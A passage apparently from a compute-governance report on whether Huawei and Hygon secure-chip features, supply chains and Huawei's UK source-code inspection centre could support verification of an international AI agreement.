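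The model stays decrypted and locked between questions, so the NPU repeats only the steps for the data. The host has access to the model's general structure because it needs the layout to prepare the task list, but the model owner can disguise the layer names.

Step 4 is necessary because encryption alone would not stop the host from adding a task that copies the weights into the answer. Dhar and colleagues illustrate the check with three operators: one copies two matrices to the NPU, one multiplies them, and one copies the result back. For each operator, the model owner computes a message authentication code (MAC), a fingerprint that only someone with the key can produce. The model owner then computes another MAC, T, over the three MACs in order and gives T to the data owner.

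Suppose that the host loads the operators at addresses 10, 20 and 30. It sends this list to the data owner, who returns two values:

P₁ = MAC(K_D, 10 ‖ 20 ‖ 30)

P₂ = MAC(K_D, T)

The NPU recomputes P₁ from the tasks actually in its queue. If the host has added a fourth task or pointed the second one at address 30, the values differ and the NPU stops. If they match, it decrypts the operators at those addresses, recomputes T from them, and checks P₂. An altered operator fails its own MAC check, and two genuine operators in the wrong order give the wrong T.

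### What a treaty verifier would need to add

In the published check, T covers the model's operators but not its weights. This gap matters more to a verifier than to a cloud customer, who has chosen to trust the model's owner to supply the advertised model. The weights have their own MAC under K_M, a key that the model owner holds. A prover could therefore encrypt different weights for a model with the same structure, and the NPU would accept them and answer the verifier's question with the wrong model. The verifier also cannot recompute T without K_M, so it has to trust the prover's claim that T describes acceptable operators.

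A firmware change could close this gap. After decrypting the model, the NPU could compute an ordinary hash of the weights and operators and sign it together with the verifier's nonce. The verifier could then confirm, without seeing the weights, that two tests used the same model. To show that the tested model is the one in public use, the prover would have to produce matching hashes from the machines that serve it.

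The design also assumes that the cloud provider runs the certificate system that the other parties use to recognise a genuine NPU. As with the PrivacyCA in KunpengSecL, the prover would then be certifying its own chips, so an agreement would have to assign certification to Huawei or the verifier.

### The prototype's performance

Dhar and colleagues built GuardAIn on an Ascend 910A without changing the hardware, by adding about 2,000 lines of code to its firmware and supporting software. The encryption runs on four general-purpose cores inside the NPU, while 32 specialised cores do most of the AI work.

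| Workload | Setting | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-neo-125M, answering | 50-token input | 16.03% |
| GPT-neo-125M, answering | 2,000-token input | 0.91% |
| Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B, answering | 2,048-token input | 0.028% |
| NanoGPT-162M, training | Batches of 4 | 0.16% |
| ResNet-152, training | Batches of 256 | 0.000339% |

The percentage falls with longer inputs because encryption time grows in proportion to input length, while the model's computation time grows faster. It is also smaller for larger models, which spend more time computing for each token (a word or part of a word) they encrypt. With randomness turned off, the protected models gave the same answers as the unprotected ones.

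Loading a model adds more overhead. GPT-neo-125M took 50% to 71% longer to load, though the increase was only 0.17 seconds. For Llama-2-7B, changing the memory map took about seven seconds when the NPU used 4-kilobyte pages. With one-gigabyte pages, it took about 15 microseconds per page. A service normally loads a model once and then answers many questions, so these delays would hardly affect a safety test.

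The training figures come from ResNet-152, a small image classifier, and NanoGPT-162M, a tiny language model that the researchers trained on Shakespeare. They judged it too expensive to train even Llama-2-7B, which took its developers 184,000 GPU hours. The largest language model they used for answering questions had 13 billion parameters. Performance is a weak objection to running GuardAIn on a single chip, but the prototype provides little direct evidence about training at the scale an agreement would probably cover.

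### What GuardAIn leaves out

GuardAIn does not protect against denial of service or side-channel attacks. The verifier would notice if the prover refused to run a test. Side channels are a more serious problem, because the prover supplies the model's operators and owns the machine. It could write an operator that ran slightly longer whenever a question mentioned a certain subject. The operator would pass the check in step 4, and the host could learn about the secret questions by timing the encrypted answers. To prevent this, the verifier could insist on examining the operators or have the NPU release every answer after a fixed delay.

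Dhar and colleagues argue that physical access to the server does not help an attacker, because all data entering and leaving the NPU is encrypted. But the model is stored unencrypted in the NPU's memory. AI chips such as Ascend use high-bandwidth memory, which, as Epoch AI explains, connects to the processor through a layer inside the chip's package rather than through a circuit board. An attacker therefore could not insert a device at a memory slot, as the TEE.fail attack did, and would probably have to open the package. A well-equipped state laboratory might manage that, and could practise on as many spare chips as it needed.

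Every protection in GuardAIn also depends on firmware signed by the manufacturer. If Huawei signed a version that skipped step 3, the host could read the test questions while the NPU still returned properly encrypted answers. The firmware's measurement would change, so a verifier with a trustworthy reference hash would detect the change. GuardAIn's code is not public, as the conference's reviewers noted, so the verifier would depend on Huawei for that hash.

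### Prototype, announcement and product

Huawei's white paper does not name any Ascend model that has the NPU TEE, but it gives an example of the TEE in use. When Celia, Huawei's phone assistant, receives a request too demanding for the phone, it sends the request to the cloud, where the model runs in the "Ascend NPU confidential computing domain". Huawei may therefore already use some version of the TEE in its own data centres. This does not mean other companies can get it, and the white paper includes a notice that customers may not be able to buy everything it describes.

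| Feature | Chip | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| GuardAIn | Ascend 910A with modified firmware | Research prototype with published measurements |
| NPU TEE | Model not named | Described by Huawei, with Celia as an example |
| PMCC | Model not named | Described by Huawei, with summary performance figures |
| Protected virtual machines based on TrustZone | A newer Kunpeng 920 model | Product with set-up instructions |
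| Protected virtual machines based on Arm CCA | Kunpeng 950 | Product with set-up instructions |
| Protection across a whole AI cluster | Future systems | Planned |

At its 2025 conference, Huawei scheduled the Ascend 950PR for early 2026, the 950DT for late 2026, the 960 for 2027 and the 970 for 2028, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Because new models are arriving so quickly, an agreement should list the exact chips and firmware versions it accepts rather than refer to "Ascend" in general.

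The white paper also lacks what an outsider would need to check an NPU's report: the report's format, Huawei's root certificate, and reference hashes for the firmware. Hygon publishes a library that handles the first two for CSV. If Huawei has not published equivalents elsewhere, an agreement would have to require them. In a sensible early test, Huawei would provide an ordinary retail Ascend server, and the verifier would try to obtain a valid report from it without Huawei's help.

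### The host side

Ascend servers often use Huawei's own Arm-based Kunpeng chips as their main processors. Arm's latest design for protected virtual machines is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), but when Huawei published its white paper, Arm servers on the market lacked full hardware support for it. Huawei's alternative, virtCCA, imitates CCA using TrustZone, an older Arm feature that divides a processor into a normal side and a secure side. A small program on the secure side manages the virtual machines' memory and prevents the host from accessing it. *virtCCA* (2023) describes tests on real Arm servers and a programming interface compatible with CCA.

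Customers can use this approach today. Huawei's documentation for a newer Kunpeng 920 model covers remote attestation of virtual machines and encryption of their memory. A separate Huawei guide for the Kunpeng 950 describes virtual machines based on CCA itself.

Both guides include "confidential device passthrough", which connects an accelerator directly to a protected virtual machine. According to Huawei's white paper, a component of the Kunpeng chip controls traffic between the two so that only that virtual machine can use the accelerator. This works even with accelerators that have no security features of their own. Huawei reports that storage drives connected this way ran as fast as with an ordinary virtual machine.

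Passthrough could help with Hygon's problem of linking an accelerator to a virtual machine, but the verifier would have to trust the host. If the accelerator cannot attest, the verifier has no evidence of which firmware it runs, or even that it is a real Ascend chip. If the accelerator cannot decrypt data, the data must be sent to it unencrypted, and someone with physical access might be able to read it. Huawei's white paper proposes giving the Kunpeng processor and the Ascend NPU each a TEE and a root of trust, and protecting the link between them. A verifier would then receive evidence from both chips, though both sets of keys would come from Huawei.

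### What European evaluators tested

Huawei's boot firmware has had more outside scrutiny than most of the Chinese components covered so far. Several parts have certificates under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. Its assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7, and a plus sign means the evaluators also applied some stricter requirements.

*Certification Report Huawei BSBC 2.0* (Kvassnes, 2022) records that the first-stage boot code reached EAL5+. SGS Brightsight, a laboratory in Delft, reviewed the code and found no exploitable vulnerability. This is useful evidence because the evaluators were outside China and could see material that Huawei does not publish. But they spent one week on attack testing and tried only logical attacks, such as feeding the code unexpected input. They did not try side-channel attacks or fault attacks, which disturb the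 chip at a critical moment, perhaps with a brief change in voltage. Huawei had not claimed that the code could resist either.

A prover with its own servers would have plenty of time to try fault attacks. If a well-timed fault made the boot code skip its signature check, the chip could start firmware that Huawei had never signed. Huawei's *Hardware RoT* claims that the security module in its Kunpeng processors defends against both kinds of attack. The hardware may well do so, but the evaluators for the BSBC certificate did not test that claim, and they ran their test on a communications processor rather than an Ascend NPU.

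TÜV Rheinland also issued a certification report for BaseBIOS 2.0, the second stage. The firmware that runs next in the security module reached EAL4+, according to TrustCB's *Certificate*. This firmware is closer to what a verifier needs, because it manages the device's identity and signs measurements for remote attestation. It can also measure memory outside the security module while the device runs, using a hardware engine that reads the memory directly. This would make it harder for altered host software to supply a false hash.

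Huawei (2023) assumed in the security target, the document that defines what the evaluators assess, that the chip would be in network equipment such as routers, in a place that no unauthorised person can enter. The certificate depends on this assumption, which Huawei added in January 2023, during the evaluation, according to the document's change log. The assumption would not hold under an AI agreement, because the people with authorised access to a Chinese data centre would work for the prover.

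The certificates also have limited formal recognition in the United States, which has signed an international arrangement under which members generally recognise such certificates only up to EAL2. A US agency could still treat the evaluation as evidence, although the full technical report is confidential.

### Research on Huawei's phone TEEs

Independent researchers have looked more closely at Huawei's phones. In 2020 Marcel Busch, Johannes Westphal and Tilo Müller published a study of TrustedCore, a TEE that Huawei had used on its phones for several years. They defeated the encryption protecting its applications and exploited a memory error to run their own code inside the TEE. Huawei reports that iTrustee, its newer TEE operating system, received an EAL4+ certificate in November 2021.

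Neither result provides much evidence about Ascend, which uses different hardware and software. Like Hygon's chips, Ascend has probably had far less outside testing than Huawei's phones.

### Training across thousands of chips

GuardAIn covers a single NPU, while a large training run spreads one model over thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data. GuardAIn's designers say that several NPUs could answer separate questions independently, each with its own copy of the model. In training, however, even chips with complete copies have to combine their results after each step.

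The prototype could not encrypt that traffic fast enough. Ascend 910A chips communicate at 60 gigabytes per second (480 gigabits), but the NPU's general-purpose cores encrypted at most 6.1 gigabytes per second, and only around 1.6 gigabytes per second with large blocks of data. The gap is probably wider for newer chips, since Forrester lists a connection speed of two terabytes per second for the Ascend 950, more than 300 times the prototype's best encryption speed. Dhar and colleagues conclude that training across chips would need dedicated encryption hardware.

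Huawei's white paper proposes such hardware under the name Unisec. Chips would have to pass a measurement check before joining a "trusted group", whose members share a master key and derive other keys from it. Huawei gives encryption speeds of hundreds of gigabits to terabits per second. It also plans to build encryption and device authentication into Unified Bus, its connection system for AI clusters. The white paper describes protection across whole clusters as a future step.

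Besides fast encryption, a verifier would need evidence that the NPUs worked together on the declared training run. An ordinary computer can check signatures from 10,000 NPUs in seconds, but the signatures alone don't provide that evidence. Each NPU's report would also have to include a hash of the group's membership list and an identifier for the run. Chips fail often at this scale, so the NPUs would also need to record every replacement. When training stopped and resumed from a saved copy of the model, a hash of that copy in the reports before and after the break would connect the two parts.

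The shared master key creates another weakness. An imitation chip with a valid Huawei certificate would receive the key on joining the group and could read the group's traffic, and perhaps forge messages from other members. For clusters, Huawei plans a "distributed" root of trust that splits keys among many hardware components, so that the failure of one does not compromise the rest. This would help against a broken or stolen chip but would do little against Huawei itself, which would have made all the components.

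## Foreign designs and foreign factories behind Chinese secure chips

Hygon and Huawei control the keys behind their attestation reports, but neither company created its chips alone. An American company manufactured Hygon's first processor from an AMD design. Huawei's processors use Arm's instruction set, and a factory in Taiwan made many of the Ascend chips now in use.

Because foreign companies helped design and make these chips, a US verifier might start with inside knowledge of them, and China could decide not to trust them for the same reason. Whether either is justified depends on who could change the root of trust at each stage of production and who could learn the secrets in it.

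### The AMD joint ventures

In 2016 AMD licensed its first-generation Zen design to two companies that it owned jointly with a Chinese partner, THATIC, which is now Hygon's parent company. According to Cutress and Wilson (2020), in *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU*, AMD held 51% of one venture, Haiguang Microelectronics (HMC), and 30% of the other, which used the Hygon name. They describe the following division of work:

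1. AMD licensed a processor core to HMC, along with a suggested layout for the rest of the chip.
2. HMC sent Hygon a floorplan, a map of where each block sits on the chip.
3. Hygon proposed changes, and AMD engineers at HMC approved or rejected them.
4. Hygon ordered chips from HMC, which had the American manufacturer GlobalFoundries make them.
5. HMC sold the finished silicon to Hygon, which packaged it in China and sold the processors there.

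In 2022, before its IPO, Hygon told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that the two ventures' licence fees totalled $380 million and covered both CPU and GPU technology. Hygon's AI accelerators therefore probably derive from AMD technology too.

AMD and the press disagreed about how much of the design AMD transferred. Engineers generate a chip's circuits from its register-transfer level (RTL) code, the most revealing form of the design, and a company with the RTL can rewrite any part of the chip. A floorplan shows where the memory controller is but not how it works. In *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV*, Tom's Hardware first reported that the Chinese venture had access to Zen's RTL. AMD replied that it had not transferred the RTL, although the venture could modify parts of the design. Cutress and Wilson likewise write that Hygon received floorplans but no RTL.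 Tom's Hardware and AMD could both be partly right if the code stayed at HMC, where AMD held the majority.

The argument became political in June 2019, when the Wall Street Journal published an investigation of the deal. It quoted Robert Spalding, a retired general and former National Security Council official, as saying that AMD had shared "the keys to the kingdom" (Fortune 2019). AMD's lawyer answered that the company had briefed the Defense and Commerce Departments from 2015 onwards, that no agency had objected, and that AMD had put protections in place against reverse engineering. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* reproduces his answer in full.

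Intel shared less with its Chinese partners, Tsinghua University and Montage Technology, which have no access to the design of its Xeon cores. Their product, Jintide, places a Chinese co-processor next to those cores to supply approved cryptography. The boundary between the American and Chinese parts is fairly clear in Jintide, unlike in a Hygon chip, which combines American and Chinese work in the same design.

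### What replaced AMD's cryptography

The Wall Street Journal also reported that AMD had removed encryption from the design it offered to China, according to Engadget's *AMD denies improperly sharing CPU tech with China* (2019). Hygon used Chinese algorithms instead. In AnandTech's *Chinese Zen-Based CPU on Sale*, Hygon engineer Hao Feng said the chip's memory encryption works much as AMD's SEV does, but with the SM algorithms.

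Outsiders have had one good chance to compare the results. Cutress and Wilson borrowed two early Hygon machines, which had apparently come from a dissolved US subsidiary of Hygon or Sugon, the Chinese server maker. They reported their measurements in AnandTech's *Hygon CPUs*. The caches, the address-translation tables and the layout of the execution units all matched Zen 1, but other features did not:

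| Feature | AMD Zen 1 | Hygon server sample |
|---|---|---|
| Simple additions and subtractions (MMX/SSE) | 2 per clock cycle | 1 per clock cycle |
| RDRAND, which returns a random number | 1,200 cycles | 800 cycles |
| RDSEED, which returns a random seed | 1,200 cycles | 12,000 cycles |
| AES instructions | Present | Missing |

The AES instructions may have been missing only from these samples, because at least one other Hygon processor in the same family reports support for them. The reviewers suspected that the arithmetic was deliberately slowed so that AMD could export the design.

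The random-number results matter more to a verifier, because an SM2 signature is only as safe as the random number k used to make it. The reviewers took the faster RDRAND as a sign of poorer random numbers. That inference is weak, because speed is little evidence of quality and they saw the same slow RDSEED on some of AMD's own chips. Ordinary programs also use these instructions, and the secure processor that signs attestation reports may use a different source of random numbers. Still, random-number generation is a natural place to hide a backdoor, and in this respect Hygon's chip differed measurably from the AMD design it was based on.

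The secure processor in AMD's chips of that generation was a small Arm core running AMD's firmware. Hygon kept much of AMD's command interface but supplies its own firmware and certificates. Hygon's chips therefore resemble AMD's most in the parts that do ordinary computing and least in the parts that make an attestation report trustworthy.

### Hygon after the 2019 listing

On 24 June 2019 the US Commerce Department put THATIC, both joint ventures and Sugon on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) gives Sugon's publicly acknowledged military customers as one reason, and treats Hygon as a risk because of Sugon's stake in it. AMD stopped transferring technology. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, had already said the venture would get no design newer than the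 first Zen.

Hygon's revenue still rose after the listing, from 379 million yuan in 2019 to 14.4 billion in 2025. Some observers had expected the listing to put the company out of business. Tom's Hardware wrote that the order effectively shut down the joint venture, and Cutress and Wilson doubted that HMC could still order silicon from GlobalFoundries. Hygon told the exchange that it had developed its later products without AMD's help but continued to use the technology it had licensed.

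According to Hygon's reply, a sample of the Hygon 2, the first chip with CSV, reached a customer in June 2019, the month of the listing. Its design must have been largely complete before AMD withdrew, so AMD's engineers at HMC may have seen it. But CSV3, the only generation of CSV that a verifier should accept, first appeared in the Hygon 5, which Hygon says AMD took no part in designing.

AMD's financial and legal ties to the ventures lasted longer than its technical help. In 2022 it still owned 51% of one venture and 30% of the other. It was entitled to royalties, and its share of the ventures' 2021 profits was about 226 million yuan. The licence also gives AMD rights to technology that Hygon derives from AMD's designs. Hygon thought AMD was unlikely to use those rights because the two companies' designs had diverged, but it acknowledged that the arrangement exposes its technology to more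 people and makes its secrets harder to protect.

At first, Hygon also bought the circuits that connect the processor to memory, PCIe devices and USB from foreign suppliers other than AMD. By 2022 it had Chinese or in-house replacements for its next generation. A backdoor in the memory connection would probably expose only encrypted data, because SEV-style designs encrypt data before it reaches that connection. The PCIe connection is more exposed because its traffic to accelerators may not be encrypted. Hygon also depended on foreign design software, some of which it had not managed to license again. Such software turns the RTL into a physical layout, so a sabotaged version could in principle change a circuit without the designers noticing.

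Hygon (海光信息, 2026) states in its annual report for 2025 that it designs its chips independently and pays other companies to manufacture, package and test them. It reports a complete domestic supply chain for packaging. It lists its largest suppliers without naming them, so a verifier can't learn from the report which factory makes the silicon. It also warns that being on the Entity List could make it lose suppliers that would be hard to replace.

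Hygon also says it designed its own microcode system, including the check on updates before they load. If so, its newer chips may not share the microcode-signature flaw in AMD's, though only a test could confirm that. Hygon's annual report describes a TPCM and a TCM built into the processor. Checking a CSV report against a separate report from the server's TCM would add little if the TCM is inside the same Hygon chip, because Hygon could falsify both reports.

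### Arm's part in Huawei's chips

Arm, a British company, licenses its technology in two main ways. A customer can buy a finished core design, whose circuits Arm knows in detail, or an architecture licence, which lets the customer design its own core to run Arm's instructions. Huawei designed the Kunpeng 920's TaiShan cores itself under an architecture licence.

The Ascend 910's AI cores use Huawei's own Da Vinci architecture, but the general-purpose cores that control them are Arm-compatible. These general-purpose cores also did the encryption in the GuardAIn prototype. The smaller Ascend 310 used Arm's ready-made Cortex-A55 cores.

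Arm's public specifications describe how features such as TrustZone and CCA should behave, which helps a verifier write tests, but not how Huawei implemented them. Huawei also supplies the first boot code, the fuses that hold the chip's secret, and the certificates, and an Arm licence covers none of these.

### Ascend from TSMC to SMIC

Taiwan's TSMC openly made Huawei's Ascend 910 from 2019 until September 2020, when US rules cut Huawei off. Huawei then turned to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. But in 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found that the die (the piece of silicon inside a chip's package) in an Ascend 910B was made by TSMC. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington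 think tank, later estimated that there were more than two million such dies.

A year later TechInsights opened samples of the Ascend 910C, which joins two dies in one package, and again found silicon from TSMC. The high-bandwidth memory next to it came from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. US rules had restricted sales of such memory to China since December 2024, so Huawei was probably using stock it had bought earlier.

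In September 2025 Huawei announced that the Ascend 950 series would use its own high-bandwidth memory. The 950PR would use a cheaper type called HiBL 1.0, and the 950DT would use the faster HiZQ 2.0. Huawei did not say who manufactures the memory. SMIC almost certainly makes the 950's main dies, because no foreign factory with a comparable process is allowed to supply Huawei.

In late 2026, a Chinese data centre could therefore contain older Ascend chips with Taiwanese dies and Korean memory alongside newer ones that are almost entirely Chinese. The model name does not always distinguish them. An agreement that accepted "the Ascend 910C" could cover dies from two factories, which would look different under a microscope because engineers have to redo a chip's layout for each factory's process.

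Foreign memory affects the root of trust less than a foreign die does. Ascend's memory holds the model's weights unencrypted, so a rigged memory chip could in theory corrupt them. But the memory chip has no signing key and could send data out only through the NPU. Its origin matters more for how many Ascend chips Huawei can build than for whether their reports can be trusted.

### Who could alter the chip and who could know its secrets

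| Stage | Hygon | Huawei's Ascend | What could be altered | What could become known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | AMD and HMC at first, now Hygon | Huawei, with Arm's instruction set | Any circuit, including the random-number generator | The whole design, but no keys added later |
| Fabrication | GlobalFoundries at first, now an unnamed supplier | TSMC for many older dies, now SMIC | Circuits on the wafer | The layout and any boot code built into it |
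| Packaging and testing | Hygon in China at first, now outside contractors | Contractors that Huawei does not publicly identify | Which die goes into the package, and whether test access stays open | The chip's secrets, if someone loads them at this stage |
| Key insertion | Hygon or a contractor working for it | Huawei, which programs the key into fuses | The chip's identity and signing keys | Every key that exists outside the chip, even briefly |
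| Firmware signing | Hygon | Huawei | Most of what the root of trust does after start-up | The signing key, and the contents of closed firmware |

The foreign companies appear only in the first two rows. A factory needs the complete layout to make the chip, and that layout includes any start-up code in read-only memory. The factory normally doesn't need the secrets that are written into the fuses afterwards.

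The stages in the last two rows give whoever controls them the most power for the least effort. Changing a circuit means preparing new manufacturing masks, waiting months for the chips and risking discovery if someone opens one, whereas a company that holds the root key can certify a nonexistent chip in a fraction of a second. Chinese companies control both of these stages for Hygon and Huawei chips, and as far as public records show they always have. Hygon also has ties to the state. Its largest shareholder in 2022, with 32%, was Sugon, which is controlled by an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

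### What a US verifier gains from the ancestry

AMD's engineers could save a US testing team a lot of time because they know how the Zen 1 secure processor starts, what its debugging connections do and where earlier attackers got in. If GlobalFoundries or TSMC still has the layout of a chip it made, inspectors could compare that layout with a sample chip from a Chinese data centre. Manufacturers normally promise their customers secrecy, so the agreement would have to release them from that promise.

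However, most of this knowledge concerns the wrong chips. Any layout that GlobalFoundries has for the first Hygon processor predates CSV. AMD's knowledge may extend to the Hygon 2, but that chip's CSV1 protection is too weak for a verifier to accept. TSMC's Ascend layouts would be more useful, but would become less so as Huawei's customers replaced those dies.

A chip could closely match a known ancestor and still contain a deliberate change. A Zen 1 die has about 4.8 billion transistors, so a Hygon die that matched 99.9999% of them would still differ in about 4,800. A saboteur would not need many more than that to rig the chip's random numbers in the way described earlier, because the chip already contains an SM4 engine that could produce them. AMD's files could not reveal the added circuit, since it was not part of AMD's design.

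A chip's design also cannot reveal its keys. The chip receives its secret after the factory has finished the circuits, so two chips with identical circuits have different keys. The private half of Hygon's root key is not in the customer's chip. If someone at Hygon keeps a copy of a chip's key, the silicon does not change, so neither AMD's original design nor a perfect photograph of the chip would show that the copy exists.

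Knowing the ancestor design therefore helps a verifier mainly with accidental flaws. The verifier is more likely to find a mistake that Hygon inherited, which is useful because a prover could exploit it without the vendor's cooperation. This knowledge helps much less with finding a backdoor that Hygon added on purpose, and it gives no protection against a false certificate.

### Whether China should distrust its own chips

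China has some grounds to suspect a backdoor in Hygon's chips. AMD designed the Zen core and had engineers at HMC who could reject Hygon's changes. If the reviewers are right that someone deliberately slowed the chips' arithmetic, AMD also prepared a special version for China. It could have hidden a backdoor in that version without endangering its American customers, as a backdoor in every Zen chip would have done. AMD's assurance that it withheld the RTL gives China more reason for suspicion, because engineers who have only a floorplan can't search the code for a backdoor.

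There is no public evidence that AMD or a US agency planted a backdoor. Hygon replaced AMD's cryptographic circuits and firmware, which are obvious places to hide one, and would have removed any backdoor there in the process. A backdoor in the processor core might have survived into later chips if Hygon kept that part of the design.

The risk that a US agency tampered with the TSMC-made Ascend dies depends on how Huawei obtained them. Until 2020, TSMC knew it was making Huawei's chips, so an agency could have tried to have them altered. Huawei obtained the later dies through an intermediary that got around the export rules. If TSMC did not know these dies were for Huawei, an agency would have had no obvious reason to target them.

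An American backdoor would mainly threaten China's secrets. It would help a Chinese prover cheat only if the prover discovered and used it. One chip could also contain both an old American backdoor that only Americans know about and a newer Chinese one that only Hygon knows about, and neither would cancel out the other.

China's move to domestic chip production gives its government less reason to fear foreign tampering, but it also makes the chips harder for the US to verify. When Huawei replaces a TSMC die with one from SMIC, the US verifier loses a factory outside China that might have supplied a reference layout. Older chips are easier for the verifier to study, but China has more reason to keep its most valuable models off them.

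## Source-code inspection centres run by Huawei and Kaspersky

A US verifier that lacks inside knowledge of a chip could ask the vendor to disclose more. Huawei and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky have both spent years trying to win over foreign governments by letting outsiders read their source code, the human-readable form of a program. The inspectors looked at phone-network equipment and antivirus software rather than secure processors, but the vendors had the same problem that Hygon would face under an AI agreement. Each vendor was asking a foreign government to rely on its product, even though its own government might order it to misuse that product.

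### Huawei's centre in Banbury

Huawei became a major supplier to British networks after it won work on an upgrade for BT in 2004. In 2010 it agreed with the British government to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), but the centre's main duty was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. (GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre later took over this work. It is unrelated to the Swiss body of the same name.)

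Staff at Huawei's centre in Britain needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and the managing director at the time of the first report had spent 40 years at GCHQ. When the centre moved in 2018, the new building had to pass two inspections, one by British security teams and one by Huawei, which wanted to be sure the building could safely hold all of its source code. The code therefore stayed on Huawei's property, where people vetted by Britain read it. A similar arrangement might suit a chip vendor that refuses to send its designs abroad.

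A parliamentary committee asked for closer supervision in 2013, and the government set up the Oversight Board the next year. A GCHQ executive chairs it and a Huawei executive is deputy chair. The board works by consensus, but GCHQ has the final say. Every year Ernst & Young audited whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre, and it reported no major concerns but did find lapses. In 2019, for example, three reports on minor flaws reached Huawei before they had formally gone to the government or the phone companies.

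The centre was always small, with 30 staff at the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016). Over nine months, 359 job applications had led to nine acceptances, but one person then withdrew. The centre had 39 staff by the end of 2019 and completed 42 evaluations of individual products that year.

When inspectors find a flaw, they normally tell GCHQ, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. If the flaw is nationally significant, they can withhold the details from Huawei until Britain has protected itself, as they did in 2019. An AI verifier would need the same right, because the details would otherwise reach the Chinese government under China's two-day reporting rule.

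Huawei later opened centres in Bonn, Brussels and Dongguan, among other places, where customers and officials can examine its products. Those centres mainly receive visitors, whereas HCSEC has a permanent staff that answers to a foreign intelligence agency. Findings from one country are also hard to apply in another. In 2019 HCSEC had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four British phone companies, and it had no evidence that other countries used the same versions.

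### Seven years of findings

The board published a report every year from 2015 to 2021. Its overall view changed sharply in 2018:

| Report | Conclusion | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | Evaluations of high quality |
| 2016 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | Three flaws needed action in live networks |
| 2017 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | The centre had met its obligations |
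| 2018 | "Limited assurance" | No proof that inspected code matched installed software |
| 2019 | "Limited assurance" | "Serious and systematic defects" and no material progress |
| 2020 | "Limited assurance" | Limited progress, and critical flaws in broadband equipment |
| 2021 | No overall improvement in quality | Good progress on individual problems |

The inspectors discovered that Huawei's headquarters had been sending only a subset of the source code to Banbury, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). Huawei had sent every package again by December 2017, and each new one contained more code than the one it replaced.

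Huawei may have had an innocent reason for sending incomplete code. Its team in China had been selecting the code for the features that British companies had bought. But inspectors cannot find a backdoor in code they never receive, so the favourable conclusions of the early years rested on weaker evidence than they appeared to. The HCSEC Oversight Board knew about the problem by the time of its third report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), and still judged the risks "sufficiently mitigated".

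An inspector can find this kind of omission by trying to build the product from the code supplied. HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed, but Huawei did not commit to providing the full code until December 2016.

### Binary equivalence

Network equipment runs binaries, which are files of instructions for the processor. A program called a compiler produces them from source code. A vendor could show inspectors clean source code and ship a binary made from different code. The inspectors therefore have to build their own binary from the source they were shown and compare it with the installed one.

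Suppose that a program unlocks a device when someone types the letter Z. The inspectors read the source, find nothing wrong and compile it. Here are the relevant bytes of their binary, in hexadecimal, next to two binaries that the vendor might have shipped:

| Binary | Instructions | Date of build |
|---|---|---|
| Built by the inspectors | 3C 5A 75 04 | 20 26 12 01 |
| Shipped, honest | 3C 5A 75 04 | 20 26 12 03 |
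| Shipped, with a backdoor | 3C 5A 90 90 | 20 26 12 03 |

On an x86 processor, the type that Intel, AMD and Hygon make, 3C 5A compares the typed letter with Z. If they differ, 75 04 skips the unlocking step. The backdoored version replaces 75 04 with the instruction 90, which does nothing, so it unlocks for any letter.

Both shipped files differ from the inspectors' file. The honest one differs only in its date, which the inspectors can explain, so they can call it equivalent to theirs. They can't explain the bytes 90 90 in the other file. In a real product with millions of bytes, this comparison works only if there are few differences and each has a known cause.

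A reproducible build is stricter than an equivalent one. The vendor removes dates and anything else that varies, so the same source and tools always produce exactly the same file. A verifier can then itself compute the reference hash for attestation. If two builds are only equivalent, even a different date changes the hash, so the verifier has to obtain the vendor's binary, account for every difference, and then add that file's hash to its approved list.

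Neither method detects a compromised compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. If the inspectors used the vendor's compiler, both binaries would contain the backdoor and would match. The inspectors would need to check the compiler too, or repeat the build with a compiler from another source.

Huawei's own engineers could not reliably produce the same binary twice. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) attributes this to the way Huawei built its software. Build computers still contained leftovers from earlier jobs, some compilers gave different results from the same input, and components with the same version number differed. By 2018 a huge effort had produced a repeatable build for one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but British companies could not install that version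 because it did not work with the rest of their networks.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) records binary equivalence for eight builds, but calls the work "a bespoke project" because Huawei's normal process did not produce matching binaries by itself. Huawei promised equivalence for all network products sold in Britain from December 2020. Getting that promise had taken a decade, with a cooperative vendor, full-time inspectors and phone companies that wanted to know whether the binaries matched.

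### Defects in the code

Matching the files shows only that the inspectors have read the right code. The code was poor. For the 2019 report, HCSEC compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The later version was supposed to include Huawei's improvements.

The earlier version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions, plus 304 partial copies. Fixing a flaw in one copy would have left it in the others. Huawei had cut the complete copies to six in the later version, which still seemed to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

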